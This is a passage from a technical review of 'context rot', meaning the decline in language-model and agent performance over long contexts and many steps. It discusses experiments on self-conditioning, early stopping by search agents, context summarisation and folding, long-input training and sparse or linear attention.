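To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the earlier answers are all correct, any drop since the first turn must come from length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no drop when the earlier answers were all correct. Their accuracy fell when a history of the same length contained wrong answers, and fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this self-conditioning,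 and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. A long series of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

The experiment separates the two effects called "context rot", that of context length and that of bad content in the context. The effect of length almost disappeared in large models, though 100 turns of one word each is a short context for an agent. The effect of bad content remained as models got larger.

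When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer lowered their accuracy, which stayed about the same at turn 100 even if every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to reach a correct result instead of continuing a pattern, or the models may have started each turn afresh because the setup deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. The first would be an improvement from training, but the second is closer to a partial reset of the context. Deleting earlier history also helped models that did not reason, while asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

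The reasoning models' notes did not refer back to their earlier answers. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier work as easily, because its edits are still in the files, so it is uncertain how far this result extends to real work. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks, and estimated that it accounted for about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't do the task.

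Reasoning also lets models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six. If every addition were equally reliable, these results would imply 99.99% accuracy per word for GPT-5 and about 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would account for a fivefold difference in length.

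### Number of steps or length of context

A more recent paper, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), attributes the decline in performance to the number of steps. Mittal gave nine models tasks such as tracking account balances or making a series of edits to a short string. Each task had 2 to 32 operations, and Mittal presented the same operations in three ways. The table shows what the measured rates of decline imply for a model with a 50% chance of success when the number of operations doubles.

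| How the model received the operations | Success after doubling their number |
|---|---|
| One per turn, with the full history | 39% |
| One per turn, with a shortened history and a running record of the state | 33% |
| All in one message | 40% |

Shortening the context made the decline steeper, and putting everything in one message barely changed it. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

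The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of length. Thirty-two short operations do not make a long context, so there was little context rot for a shorter history to reduce. Shortening the history also removed the models' earlier working, which may have been useful. The result is a good warning against careless truncation, but it is little evidence about an agent with 300,000 tokens of old test output in its context.

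In another task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with 4 links, 67% of the time with 8 and 27% with 16. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 100% to 20% to 7%. These declines are steeper than compounding errors alone would produce. If DeepSeek-V3 had been equally reliable at every step, a 27% success rate over 16 links would imply 72% over 4, not 100%. Across all the tasks, Mittal found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Rot or self-conditioning could explain that drop, but so could a single early mistake that carried through to every later balance.

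All nine models are old or small by late-2026 standards. The commercial ones are Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the largest open one is DeepSeek-V3. Their collapse within 16 steps therefore doesn't show how current agents perform.

Mittal's projections for longer tasks do not follow from the stated method either. Mittal projects success rates of 42% over 8 steps and 24% over 100 from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%, and $0.61^{100}$ is effectively zero. The projected rates would require reliabilities of about 0.90 and 0.986 per step, respectively. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce numbers like Mittal's, since a few nearly perfect combinations would raise the average, but the result would not describe any particular agent.

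### Search agents that stop early

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the ways long runs end. They gave four open models questions that require many searches, such as identifying a person from several obscure clues. The questions came from the benchmarks BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and could take up to 100 turns.

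A run could end with the agent giving a confident answer, giving an answer while admitting that some clues did not fit, giving up, or reaching a limit without answering. Another model sorted the runs into these four categories, and its labels matched those of human annotators 98.7% of the time on a sample of 300. The table shows the results on BrowseComp, where Xia and colleagues ran 100 questions five times each.

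| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Unsure and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |

No run on BrowseComp filled the context window or used up its turns. Most failures came from agents that stopped early, either without an answer or with an uncertain one. Early stopping was less common on the other two benchmarks. GLM-4.7, for example, stopped early in 58.2% of runs on BrowseComp, 26.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 17.0% on xbench-DeepSearch.

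Accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer, and long runs usually ended with the agent giving up or giving a doubtful answer. Some of this is a selection effect, because agents finish easy questions quickly and the long runs are mostly those in which the agent has already failed several times. Xia and colleagues therefore looked at questions that the same model usually got right. When the model failed on one of these, it still often gave up or answered doubtfully, especially on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, so difficulty alone does not explain why agents stop.

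They also labelled each step according to whether the agent was struggling, either by repeating failed attempts or by making no progress. Runs with more struggling were more likely to end in giving up or doubt than other runs of similar length, and longer runs were more likely to end that way than shorter ones with a similar amount of struggling. This is consistent with length and past failures both doing harm, but it doesn't prove that they do, because nobody added failed searches to a run while keeping everything else the same, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong sums.

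Whenever an agent gave up or returned a doubtful wrong answer, Xia and colleagues told it to continue searching, up to twice per run. On BrowseComp, this reduced the share of runs ending in either way from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. On the other benchmarks, the share changed by at most 0.2 points. Evidently, the agents weren't stopping just because nobody had told them to continue.

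GLM-5.0 failed less often on BrowseComp than its predecessor, GLM-4.7. It gave up or submitted an uncertain, wrong answer in 44.8% of runs, down from 58.2%. But these two outcomes still made up 81% of its failures, compared with 88% for GLM-4.7.

### What shorter contexts changed

Xia and colleagues then tried seven ways of keeping the context short. Three replaced the history with a summary when it reached a set length, every ten turns, or when the agent was struggling. Three discarded old search results, in one case with summaries as well. The last let the main agent assign parts of the search to sub-agents, which worked in separate contexts and returned only summaries of their findings. The table gives the results on BrowseComp.

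| Method | Qwen3.5 correct | Qwen3.5 tool calls per run | Qwen3.5 gave up, or unsure and wrong | Qwen3.5 no answer | GLM-4.7 correct | GLM-4.7 tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0% | 33.8% | 27.7 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% | 49.0% | 62.8 |
| Summary every ten turns | 46.6% | 53.7 | 1.8% | 38.4% | 44.0% | 65.3 |
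| Summary when struggling | 45.8% | 53.4 | 4.6% | 37.0% | 46.8% | 58.6 |
| Discard all but the last result at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% | 46.0% | 46.3 |
| Keep results from the last three turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% | 42.0% | 50.3 |
| Keep the last three, with summaries | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% | 44.6% | 50.1 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% | 44.0% | 65.8 |

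Every method raised accuracy on this benchmark, and sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 35.0% to 54.0%. But every method also led to many more tool calls, and Qwen3.5 made more than two and a half times as many with sub-agents. An agent that searches more should find more answers even if its context doesn't hurt its performance, so the 19-point gain is not a measure of context rot.

The extra searching may itself be partly a result of the shorter context, though. The agents with full histories had turns left and did not use them effectively, even when told to continue. If a history full of failures made them stop, then a shorter context helps by leading them to search more. But the same numbers would appear if summaries merely made agents slower to finish.

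Xia and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by comparing methods at the same number of tool calls. Agents with full histories made up to eight independent attempts at each question, and agents with shortened contexts made up to four. In both cases, the researchers discarded doubtful answers and took a majority vote. The best method of shortening the context still scored higher on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where early stopping was rarer, full histories did as well or better. Extra searching therefore does not explain the whole gain on the first two benchmarks, although choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results somewhat overstates the advantage of shorter contexts.

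Discarding old results raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 65.6% to 77.2%, while tool calls rose only from 15.5 to 20.6 per run. This also suggests that discarding old results has a benefit beyond allowing more searches.

Shortening the context reduced how often agents gave up much more than it improved their accuracy. When the context was summarised at 32,000 tokens, the share of Qwen3.5's runs that ended in giving up or a tentative wrong answer fell by 51 points. Its accuracy rose by less than 12 points, and 38% of runs reached a limit without an answer. Summarising at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000 cut the share of early stops from 20.2% to 2.4% and raised the average number of tool calls from 41.7 to 57.7, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, well within the variation between repeated runs. Many of the agents that stopped early would probably not have found the answer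 within 100 turns anyway.

These results also allow a small version of the reset check, since the advantage of a shorter context should shrink in newer models if context rot is temporary. On BrowseComp, keeping the last three results with summaries added 10.8 points to GLM-4.7's accuracy and 9.6 to GLM-5.0's. Sub-agents added 10.2 points for GLM-4.7 and 15.4 for GLM-5.0. The advantage did not clearly shrink with summaries, and it grew with sub-agents, perhaps because GLM-5.0 is better at delegating. This favours the view that context rot will last, but the evidence comes from one pair of models on 100 questions.

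The study covers only open models, because commercial ones usually hide the reasoning that Xia and colleagues needed to classify the runs. It is also unclear whether coding agents stop early for the same reasons, since they can see from a failing test that they have not finished.

### The same office task with more to read

Other experiments set the length in advance, whereas in Xia and colleagues' runs it depended on what the agent did. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task was part of a longer history, mainly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

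*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) keeps the instructions the same and adds material to the agent's environment. In one task, the agent must collect the details of final exams from a university's course pages and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. A program can generate any number of courses, announcements and emails. There are 15 such tasks, each with five versions at every length. The lengths range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and measure how much text the agent would have to read to see everything relevant.

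| Model | Success at 8,000 tokens | Success at 64,000 | Success at 128,000 | Retention at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 29% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 14% |
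| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 11% |

Some of these losses come from overflowing the context window rather than from context rot. In the 128,000-token setting, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, so the harness cut off the beginning. DeepSeek-V3.2's runs were also too long for its window. The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are better evidence of rot, because their runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, well inside their windows of 400,000 and about a million. Their scores were still about half and two thirds lower, respectively, than on short tasks.

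More material in *LOCA-bench* can also mean more work for the agent. A university with more courses, for example, has more exams to record, and the agent can make a mistake on each one. The losses therefore reflect both context rot and compounding errors, and probably overstate the effect of length alone.

The agents' behaviour suggests that compounding is not the only cause of their failures. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most of them stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. In one failed run, an agent looking for certain products in an online shop fetched the first 100, found no match and finished, although the shop had more than 200. This resembles the early stopping of the search agents. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

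Zeng and colleagues also tested ways of reducing the context at 128,000 tokens. The most effective was to let the model write a short program that called the tools and returned only the final result. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 21.3% to 30.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Unlike the methods in Xia and colleagues' experiment, it also shortened the runs, by a quarter to almost a half, so extra computation can't explain the gain. But a program also goes through every page of results and counts without error, which would help even an agent with no context rot.

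Summaries made little difference here. GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 2.7 points and Gemini 3 Flash's rose by the same amount, but with 75 runs each, these changes could easily be chance. A spreadsheet task may depend on many details that a summary leaves out, whereas a search for one name can succeed without them.

The experiment dates from February 2026. Later models from Anthropic and OpenAI made large gains near a million tokens on MRCR and GraphWalks, but Zeng and colleagues' results can't show whether those gains carry over to agents.

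### Decline with a fresh context

Performance can also fall over a long project even when the agent's context does not build up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build a program and then extend it several times as the requirements changed. One project begins with a tool that searches Python files for exact text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. The 36 projects have 196 stages in total, which the benchmark calls checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new conversation and sees only the new requirements and the code from earlier conversations.

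Hidden tests check the program after every stage. Across 15 models, the pass rate on the core tests, which cover what the requirements explicitly describe, fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. The average cost of a stage more than doubled. The code also got worse by two measures. In 77% of projects, complexity became more concentrated in a few functions, and in 75.5% the share of redundant code rose. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

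Accumulated conversation can't explain this decline, because the agent's context was reset between stages. Some rot could still occur within a stage, since the agent has more code to read each time. But an agent can also fail because its predecessor made a poor design choice. Resets don't remove that kind of error, since they clear the conversation but not the files.

It is less clear that bad code causes the failures. Later requirements may simply be harder, and Orlanski and colleagues did not test agents extending good code at the same stages. Their measure of tangled code had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.02), while program size had a modest negative one (−0.21). Instructions to write cleaner code made it less tangled and repetitive but did not raise the share of stages at which all tests passed.

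Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for more recent models. "All new tests" in the table means every test for the current stage, and the last column also requires passing all tests from earlier stages. The models ran at different effort settings.

| Model | Core tests | All new tests | All new and earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 17.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
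| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (medium effort) | 65.8% | 29.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra-high effort) | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |

Anthropic's newer models are clearly better than Claude Opus 4.5, but progress since GPT-5.5 has been slow. In the last column, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three stages out of 196, and at medium effort it only matches GPT-5.5's score at high effort. These agents are far from being able to extend a program repeatedly without breaking something.

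The scores are averages over all stages, so they don't show whether the newest models decline more slowly from the first stage to the last. A model could raise its average by doing better at the start and still decline just as much by the end. The last two columns give a rough indication. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all the new tests at 34 stages, and at 18 of those (53%) its program also passed every earlier test. The figures are 32 of 62 (52%) for GPT-6 Astra and 26 of 54 (48%) for Claude Fable 5.1. The newest models pass all the new tests at more stages, but at those stages their programs are no more likely to pass every earlier test too.

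## Experiments that change the training or the attention mechanism

When a new model uses long inputs better than the old one, the cause is seldom clear from its scores, because developers usually change the size, training data and design together. GLM-5, for example, has about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, a longer context window and a different form of attention. Experiments that change only a model's training or its attention give better evidence about causes. They show that extra training can greatly improve a model's use of long inputs, though mostly at the lengths and on the kinds of task that the training covers. New forms of attention clearly reduce the computation needed to process long inputs, but there is little evidence that they reduce context rot.

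### How a model gets a long window

Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Developers therefore do most pretraining on short sequences and lengthen them later. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model that started with 4,000-token sequences. Its developers then continued pretraining on a trillion tokens of text at a sequence length of 32,000, 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. The longest stage made up less than 0.2% of the base model's 28.5 trillion training tokens.

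Long texts are scarce, so the developers gave them extra weight in the later stages of training and created more. They combined source files with related bug reports and fixes, generated artificial agent trajectories, and interleaved very similar texts to try to reduce the model's neglect of the middle of its context. The 200,000-token stage also improved performance on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, as the undertraining explanation predicts.

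The same stage included a small amount of training data modelled on MRCR, the test with several identical requests. At least one developer therefore trains on that format, so a high MRCR score can come partly from practice.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, GLM-5 learns to imitate worked examples up to 202,752 tokens long. Some of these are agent runs that contain mistakes. The developers left the mistakes in the context but did not train the model to reproduce them, so it practised recovering from errors. This training targets the weakness that Sinha and colleagues called self-conditioning, where wrong answers in a model's history lead to more wrong answers.

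The last stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the attempts. Some developers use questions about long documents as tasks. GLM-5's agentic reinforcement learning included more than 10,000 software problems whose solutions automatic tests could check.

### Stretching positions without retraining

A model that has trained only on distances up to 32,768 tokens can fail badly beyond them. Developers often rescale positions so that longer distances fall within the familiar range. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, measured how far rescaling can go without any further training. Their method, from NVIDIA, divides each distant token's position by

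$$c = \max\left(1, \left\lceil \frac{L}{w} \right\rceil\right)$$

and rounds down, where $L$ is the current length and $w$ is the window used in pretraining. With 131,072 tokens and a window of 32,768, $c$ is 4, so positions 100,000 to 100,003 all become 25,000. The nearest 2,048 tokens keep their exact positions. These turn out to be essential, because without them Qwen3-8B's score on *RULER* at 128,000 tokens was 1.6 instead of 71.0.

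The table gives *RULER* scores for a larger Qwen3 model with a 256,000-token window. YaRN rescales positions by a fixed factor.

| Input length (tokens) | Unmodified | YaRN | Jet-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 74.7 | 62.2 | 74.7 |
| 512,000 | 67.2 | 59.8 | 72.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 26.8 | 57.7 | 64.0 |

The unmodified model's score at a million tokens is 36% of its score at 256,000 tokens. Jet-Long raises that share to 86%. YaRN has the highest share, 93%, but only because it lowers the model's score at 256,000 tokens by 12 points.

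The unmodified model collapses outside its stated window, so the collapse is not context rot. Jet-Long changes nothing inside that window, so any rot there remains. If a company applied Jet-Long and advertised a million-token window, the drop from 74.7 to 64.0 would count as context rot because it would fall within the stated window.

### Practice on long documents

*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, compares a model before and after training on long inputs. The lab trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which already had a 256,000-token window, using reinforcement learning on 14,100 questions. The inputs averaged about 34,000 tokens, and the longest had just under 120,000.

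To write the questions, language models extracted facts from documents and linked facts that were far apart. The lab removed any question that the model could answer without the documents, then added irrelevant documents to the rest. The model had to give the same answer however much padding surrounded the evidence, so it was practicing the task used in the controlled experiments with filler. However, the lab discarded questions that the model never answered correctly after padding. This excluded the most severe cases of context rot, although the model would have learned little from them, since reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success.

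| Test | Input length (tokens) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongBench v2*, short | under 32,000 | 59.4 | 62.8 | +3.3 |
| *LongBench v2*, medium | 32,000–128,000 | 43.7 | 54.0 | +10.2 |
| *LongBench v2*, long | over 128,000 | 42.6 | 45.4 | +2.8 |
| CorpusQA | average 92,800 | 71.6 | 81.3 | +9.7 |
| MRCR | average 36,500 | 51.3 | 83.0 | +31.7 |

The *LongBench v2* results are the most useful for judging context rot. The benchmark's long and short questions differ, but the model answered the same ones before and after training. Its score on medium-length questions rose from 74% to 86% of its score on short ones. The training therefore reduced context rot without any change to the model's architecture.

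On the longest inputs, the relative score rose only from 71.7% to 72.3%. The model answered three more of the 108 long questions correctly, compared with 22 more of the 215 medium ones. The benefit seems to fade in the longest group, which lies mostly or entirely beyond the training lengths, though 108 questions are too few to exclude a moderately larger gain. Developers could train on longer inputs, but if each extension of the window needs its own long-input training, advertised windows can remain longer than effective ones.

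The gains also depended on the type of task. The training data included finding particular items in long dialogues, which is similar to MRCR, and calculating across several documents, which is similar to CorpusQA. *QwenLong-L1.5* attributes its largest gains to longer inputs, but MRCR had by far the largest gain and the shortest inputs of the three tests in the table. Familiarity with the task better explains MRCR's gain. Scores on three other document tests rose by 3 to 5 points. On LongMemEval, a test of questions about long chat histories, the score rose from 60.8 to 76.4. Results on four tests of agents' memory ranged from a gain of 5.8 points to a loss of 1.9.

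Tongyi Lab also trained the model to handle inputs that exceed its window. The model read a text in chunks, updated its notes after each one, and then answered from the notes. A training stage focused on this skill raised the model's MRCR score on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens from 12.7 to 20.3, but the model got worse at reading whole inputs. Its average on the six main tests fell from 71.6 to 68.5, and its *LongBench v2* score fell from 57.7 to 47.9. The lab then merged this model's weights with those of earlier versions and trained it further. The average rose to 71.8, but the *LongBench v2* score recovered only to 55.3.

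These results are direct evidence that training a model to handle long material in one way can make it worse at another. A similar trade-off could have caused the drop in Claude Opus 4.7's MRCR score. The results also make it harder to test whether resets still help newer models, since a model may do better from notes simply because it was trained to use them.

### Rewarding whole runs

In agentic reinforcement learning, the reward often comes only at the end of a run. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. If run $i$ earns reward $r_i$ in a group of $n$ runs, its advantage is

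$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Training makes the actions in a run with a positive advantage more likely and those in a run with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an agent tries four times to fix the shop's discount-code bug. One fix passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful run gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each failed run gets about −0.58.

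In plain GRPO, every token that the agent wrote in a run receives that run's advantage. If a failed run had 200 steps and the agent went wrong only at step 140, training also discourages the 139 good steps before it. It also rewards pointless detours in successful runs. These errors tend to average out over many runs, but slowly. If reopening a file before editing it raised the chance of success from 50% to 51%, a developer would need about 20,000 runs with the habit and 20,000 without it to see that difference at twice its standard error from final outcomes alone. Training uses runs more efficiently than this comparison because it pools evidence from similar steps across many tasks, but small habits that keep a long context usable are still hard to learn from one final reward.

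Hard tasks make the problem worse. If all the runs in a group fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails all four about 81% of the time.

Long runs are also harder to use in training. GLM-5's developers kept updating the model while runs were in progress so that computers would not sit idle, and they discarded runs that had started under a version that was too old. The longest runs were therefore the most likely to be discarded, even though they contain the histories that agents most need to practice on.

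### Training an agent to fold its context

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested agentic reinforcement learning on one open model, Seed-OSS-36B, with several ways of handling its history. In the paper's own method, the agent can open a branch for part of a task, such as searching a codebase. When the agent finishes the branch, it returns a short message to the main conversation, and the harness removes the intermediate steps.

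Agents trained only on the success or failure of the whole run still left bulky tool results in the main conversation, or finished a subtask and kept working in the same branch. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties for individual tokens. For example, once the main conversation fills more than half of the window, the penalty for work done there is as large as the reward for success. They limited the adjusted reward to between 0 and 1, so the penalties affect only runs that succeed. In the discount-code example, a penalised token in the successful run would get an advantage of −0.58, the same as a token in a failed run, while the other tokens would keep their 1.73.

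The table shows the share of tasks solved before and after training. BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems.

| How the agent handles its history | Window (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus, before | BrowseComp-Plus, after | SWE-bench, before | SWE-bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 327,000 | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
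| Keeps everything | 32,000 | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Summarises when full | 32,000 | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folds, final reward only | 32,000 | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folds, with penalties | 32,000 | 42.0% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

The agent with the full history in a large window gained the least from agentic training, 6.2 points on the research questions and 2.2 on the software problems. It should have gained the most if the training mainly repaired context rot. Before training, it beat both agents with shortened histories. Afterwards, the folding agent matched or beat it with an active context a tenth as large.

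The fairest comparison is between agents that received only the final reward. On the research questions, the folding agent scored 2.7 points higher than the full-history agent, a difference of about four questions out of 150 that could easily be chance. Adding the penalties increased the lead to eight points, but the full-history agent had no equivalent help. The folding agent with penalties also made almost twice as many tool calls, so part of its lead may come from searching more. On the software problems, it solved three more tasks out of 500 than the full-history agent.

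The experiment shows that training improves both the use of long contexts and the alternatives to them. It does not show that full histories become a handicap after training. All the research questions used for training and testing came from the same benchmark, so the gains on them are a poor guide to other kinds of search.

Training an agent to shorten its own history can also be unstable. Unlike an ordinary action, a summary changes what the agent can read of its history at every later step, so training that alters how the agent writes summaries also alters the inputs for its later decisions. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by computing separate training signals for summaries and actions, and by adding a term that encourages consistency with the full context.

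None of these stages removed context rot from GLM-5 itself. After continued pretraining at 200,000 tokens and agentic reinforcement learning, its developers still found that accuracy fell substantially in very long contexts, such as those beyond 100,000 tokens, about half the length they had trained it on.

### Whether short-input skill suffers

In Tongyi Lab's experiment, training on long inputs did not make the model worse at ordinary short tasks. Its score rose by 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and by 0.9 on graduate-level science questions. It fell by 0.3 on one set of competition mathematics problems and rose by 3.7 on another.

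Continued pretraining can do more harm. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), by the OneRec team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a control experiment in which the team took a 4-billion-parameter model it had already trained at 128,000 tokens and trained it the same way on another 16 to 23 billion tokens. The model's average on nine general tests fell from 66.4 to 64.9. Its *RULER* score fell from 86.7 to 83.1 at 32,000 tokens and hardly changed at 128,000, going from 71.7 to 72.0. The team suspects that the model forgot earlier skills because the long-context data differed from its original pretraining data.

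A smaller model, with 1.9 billion parameters, gave a similar result. During training on up to 51 billion additional tokens, its score at a context length of 128,000 tokens ranged from 63.2 to 66.8, compared with 65.3 at the start.

Training on more long sequences therefore does not necessarily reduce context rot. The successful training in *QwenLong-L1.5* differed by using questions that required the model to combine distant evidence and by rewarding correct answers. Predicting the next token in a long document often requires only the last few paragraphs, so a model can train on many long documents with little practice at using distant text. Undertraining remains a plausible cause of context rot, but the tasks a model is trained to do with long inputs seem to matter as much as the number of long inputs it sees.

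### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to only a small selection of earlier ones. GLM-5 uses a version from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the model then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a context of 200,000 tokens, that is about 1% of the text. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but this takes much less computation than ordinary attention. According to *GLM-5*, the method reduces attention computation on long sequences by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

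Selecting tokens this way could also reduce context rot in principle, because unselected tokens can't take attention away from the relevant one. But an indexer that selects for relevance will tend to include similar distractors too, such as outdated copies of a file. And if it misses the relevant token, the layer cannot attend to that token at all.

Zhipu's experiments show that sparse attention roughly preserves long-input performance. When the developers added an indexer to a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained only that component, its *RULER* score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.2 to 71.4. After they trained the whole model on another 150 billion tokens, it scored 0.35 points below the original at 128,000 tokens and 1.7 points above it at 64,000. The extra training could account for the gain at 64,000. On four tests at 128,000 tokens, the sparse version of GLM-5's base model scored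 higher than the full-attention version on two, lower on one and the same on one.

The model keeps every token in memory, but each layer reads only the tokens that its indexer selects, and the poor results before full training show that selection can fail. *GLM-5* calls this form of attention "lossless by construction", which is therefore too strong. During reinforcement learning, performance collapsed after a few steps when the software could choose slightly different tokens from the same scores. The developers switched to a consistent but slower method. They also froze the indexer, so agentic training did not directly train it to select from an agent's history.

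DeepSeek's later models also compress the context. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers combine the stored keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, then select the most relevant entries. Other layers compress much more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 read a copy of the context compressed 128 to 1. At a million tokens, that copy has about 7,800 entries.

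*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes the two kinds of layer as ways to save memory and computation, and DeepSeek presents them similarly. *DeepSeek-V4* credits them with making million-token contexts practical, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) emphasises the lower cost of running agents on long tasks. Cheaper attention could still reduce context rot indirectly, by letting developers train on more long documents and agent runs for the same money.

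### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention reduces computation more drastically. Each layer updates a fixed-size memory as it processes the text, so computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square. Because Zhou's limit on recall applies to this memory, designers usually combine linear layers with full-attention layers. Other hybrids use sliding-window layers, which attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens.

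Zhipu converted half of the layers in GLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to forms that need less computation and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, and SimpleGDN is Zhipu's simplified version of it. RepoQA tests whether a model can find a particular function in a large body of code.

| Attention in half of the layers | *RULER*, 64,000 tokens | *RULER*, 128,000 | MRCR, 128,000 | RepoQA, 128,000 |
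|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (original model) | 85.4 | 75.3 | 35.4 | 65.8 |
| Sliding window, every other layer | 65.9 | 44.9 | 28.8 | 39.3 |
| Sliding window, selected layers | 83.7 | 69.6 | 33.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 76.8 | 64.0 | 30.2 | 56.2 |
| SimpleGDN | 81.8 | 67.0 | 31.3 | 58.5 |

Every more efficient version did worse than the original, and on *RULER* the gap grew with length. Some of the loss at 128,000 tokens may have occurred because the additional training used sequences of only 64,000 tokens, whereas the original model had been fine-tuned at 128,000. However, SimpleGDN beat the original on one test, by 4.5 points at 128,000 tokens. That test requires a model to learn a task from many examples in its context. A memory that blends many examples may be better suited to that than to a test that requires an exact line of code.

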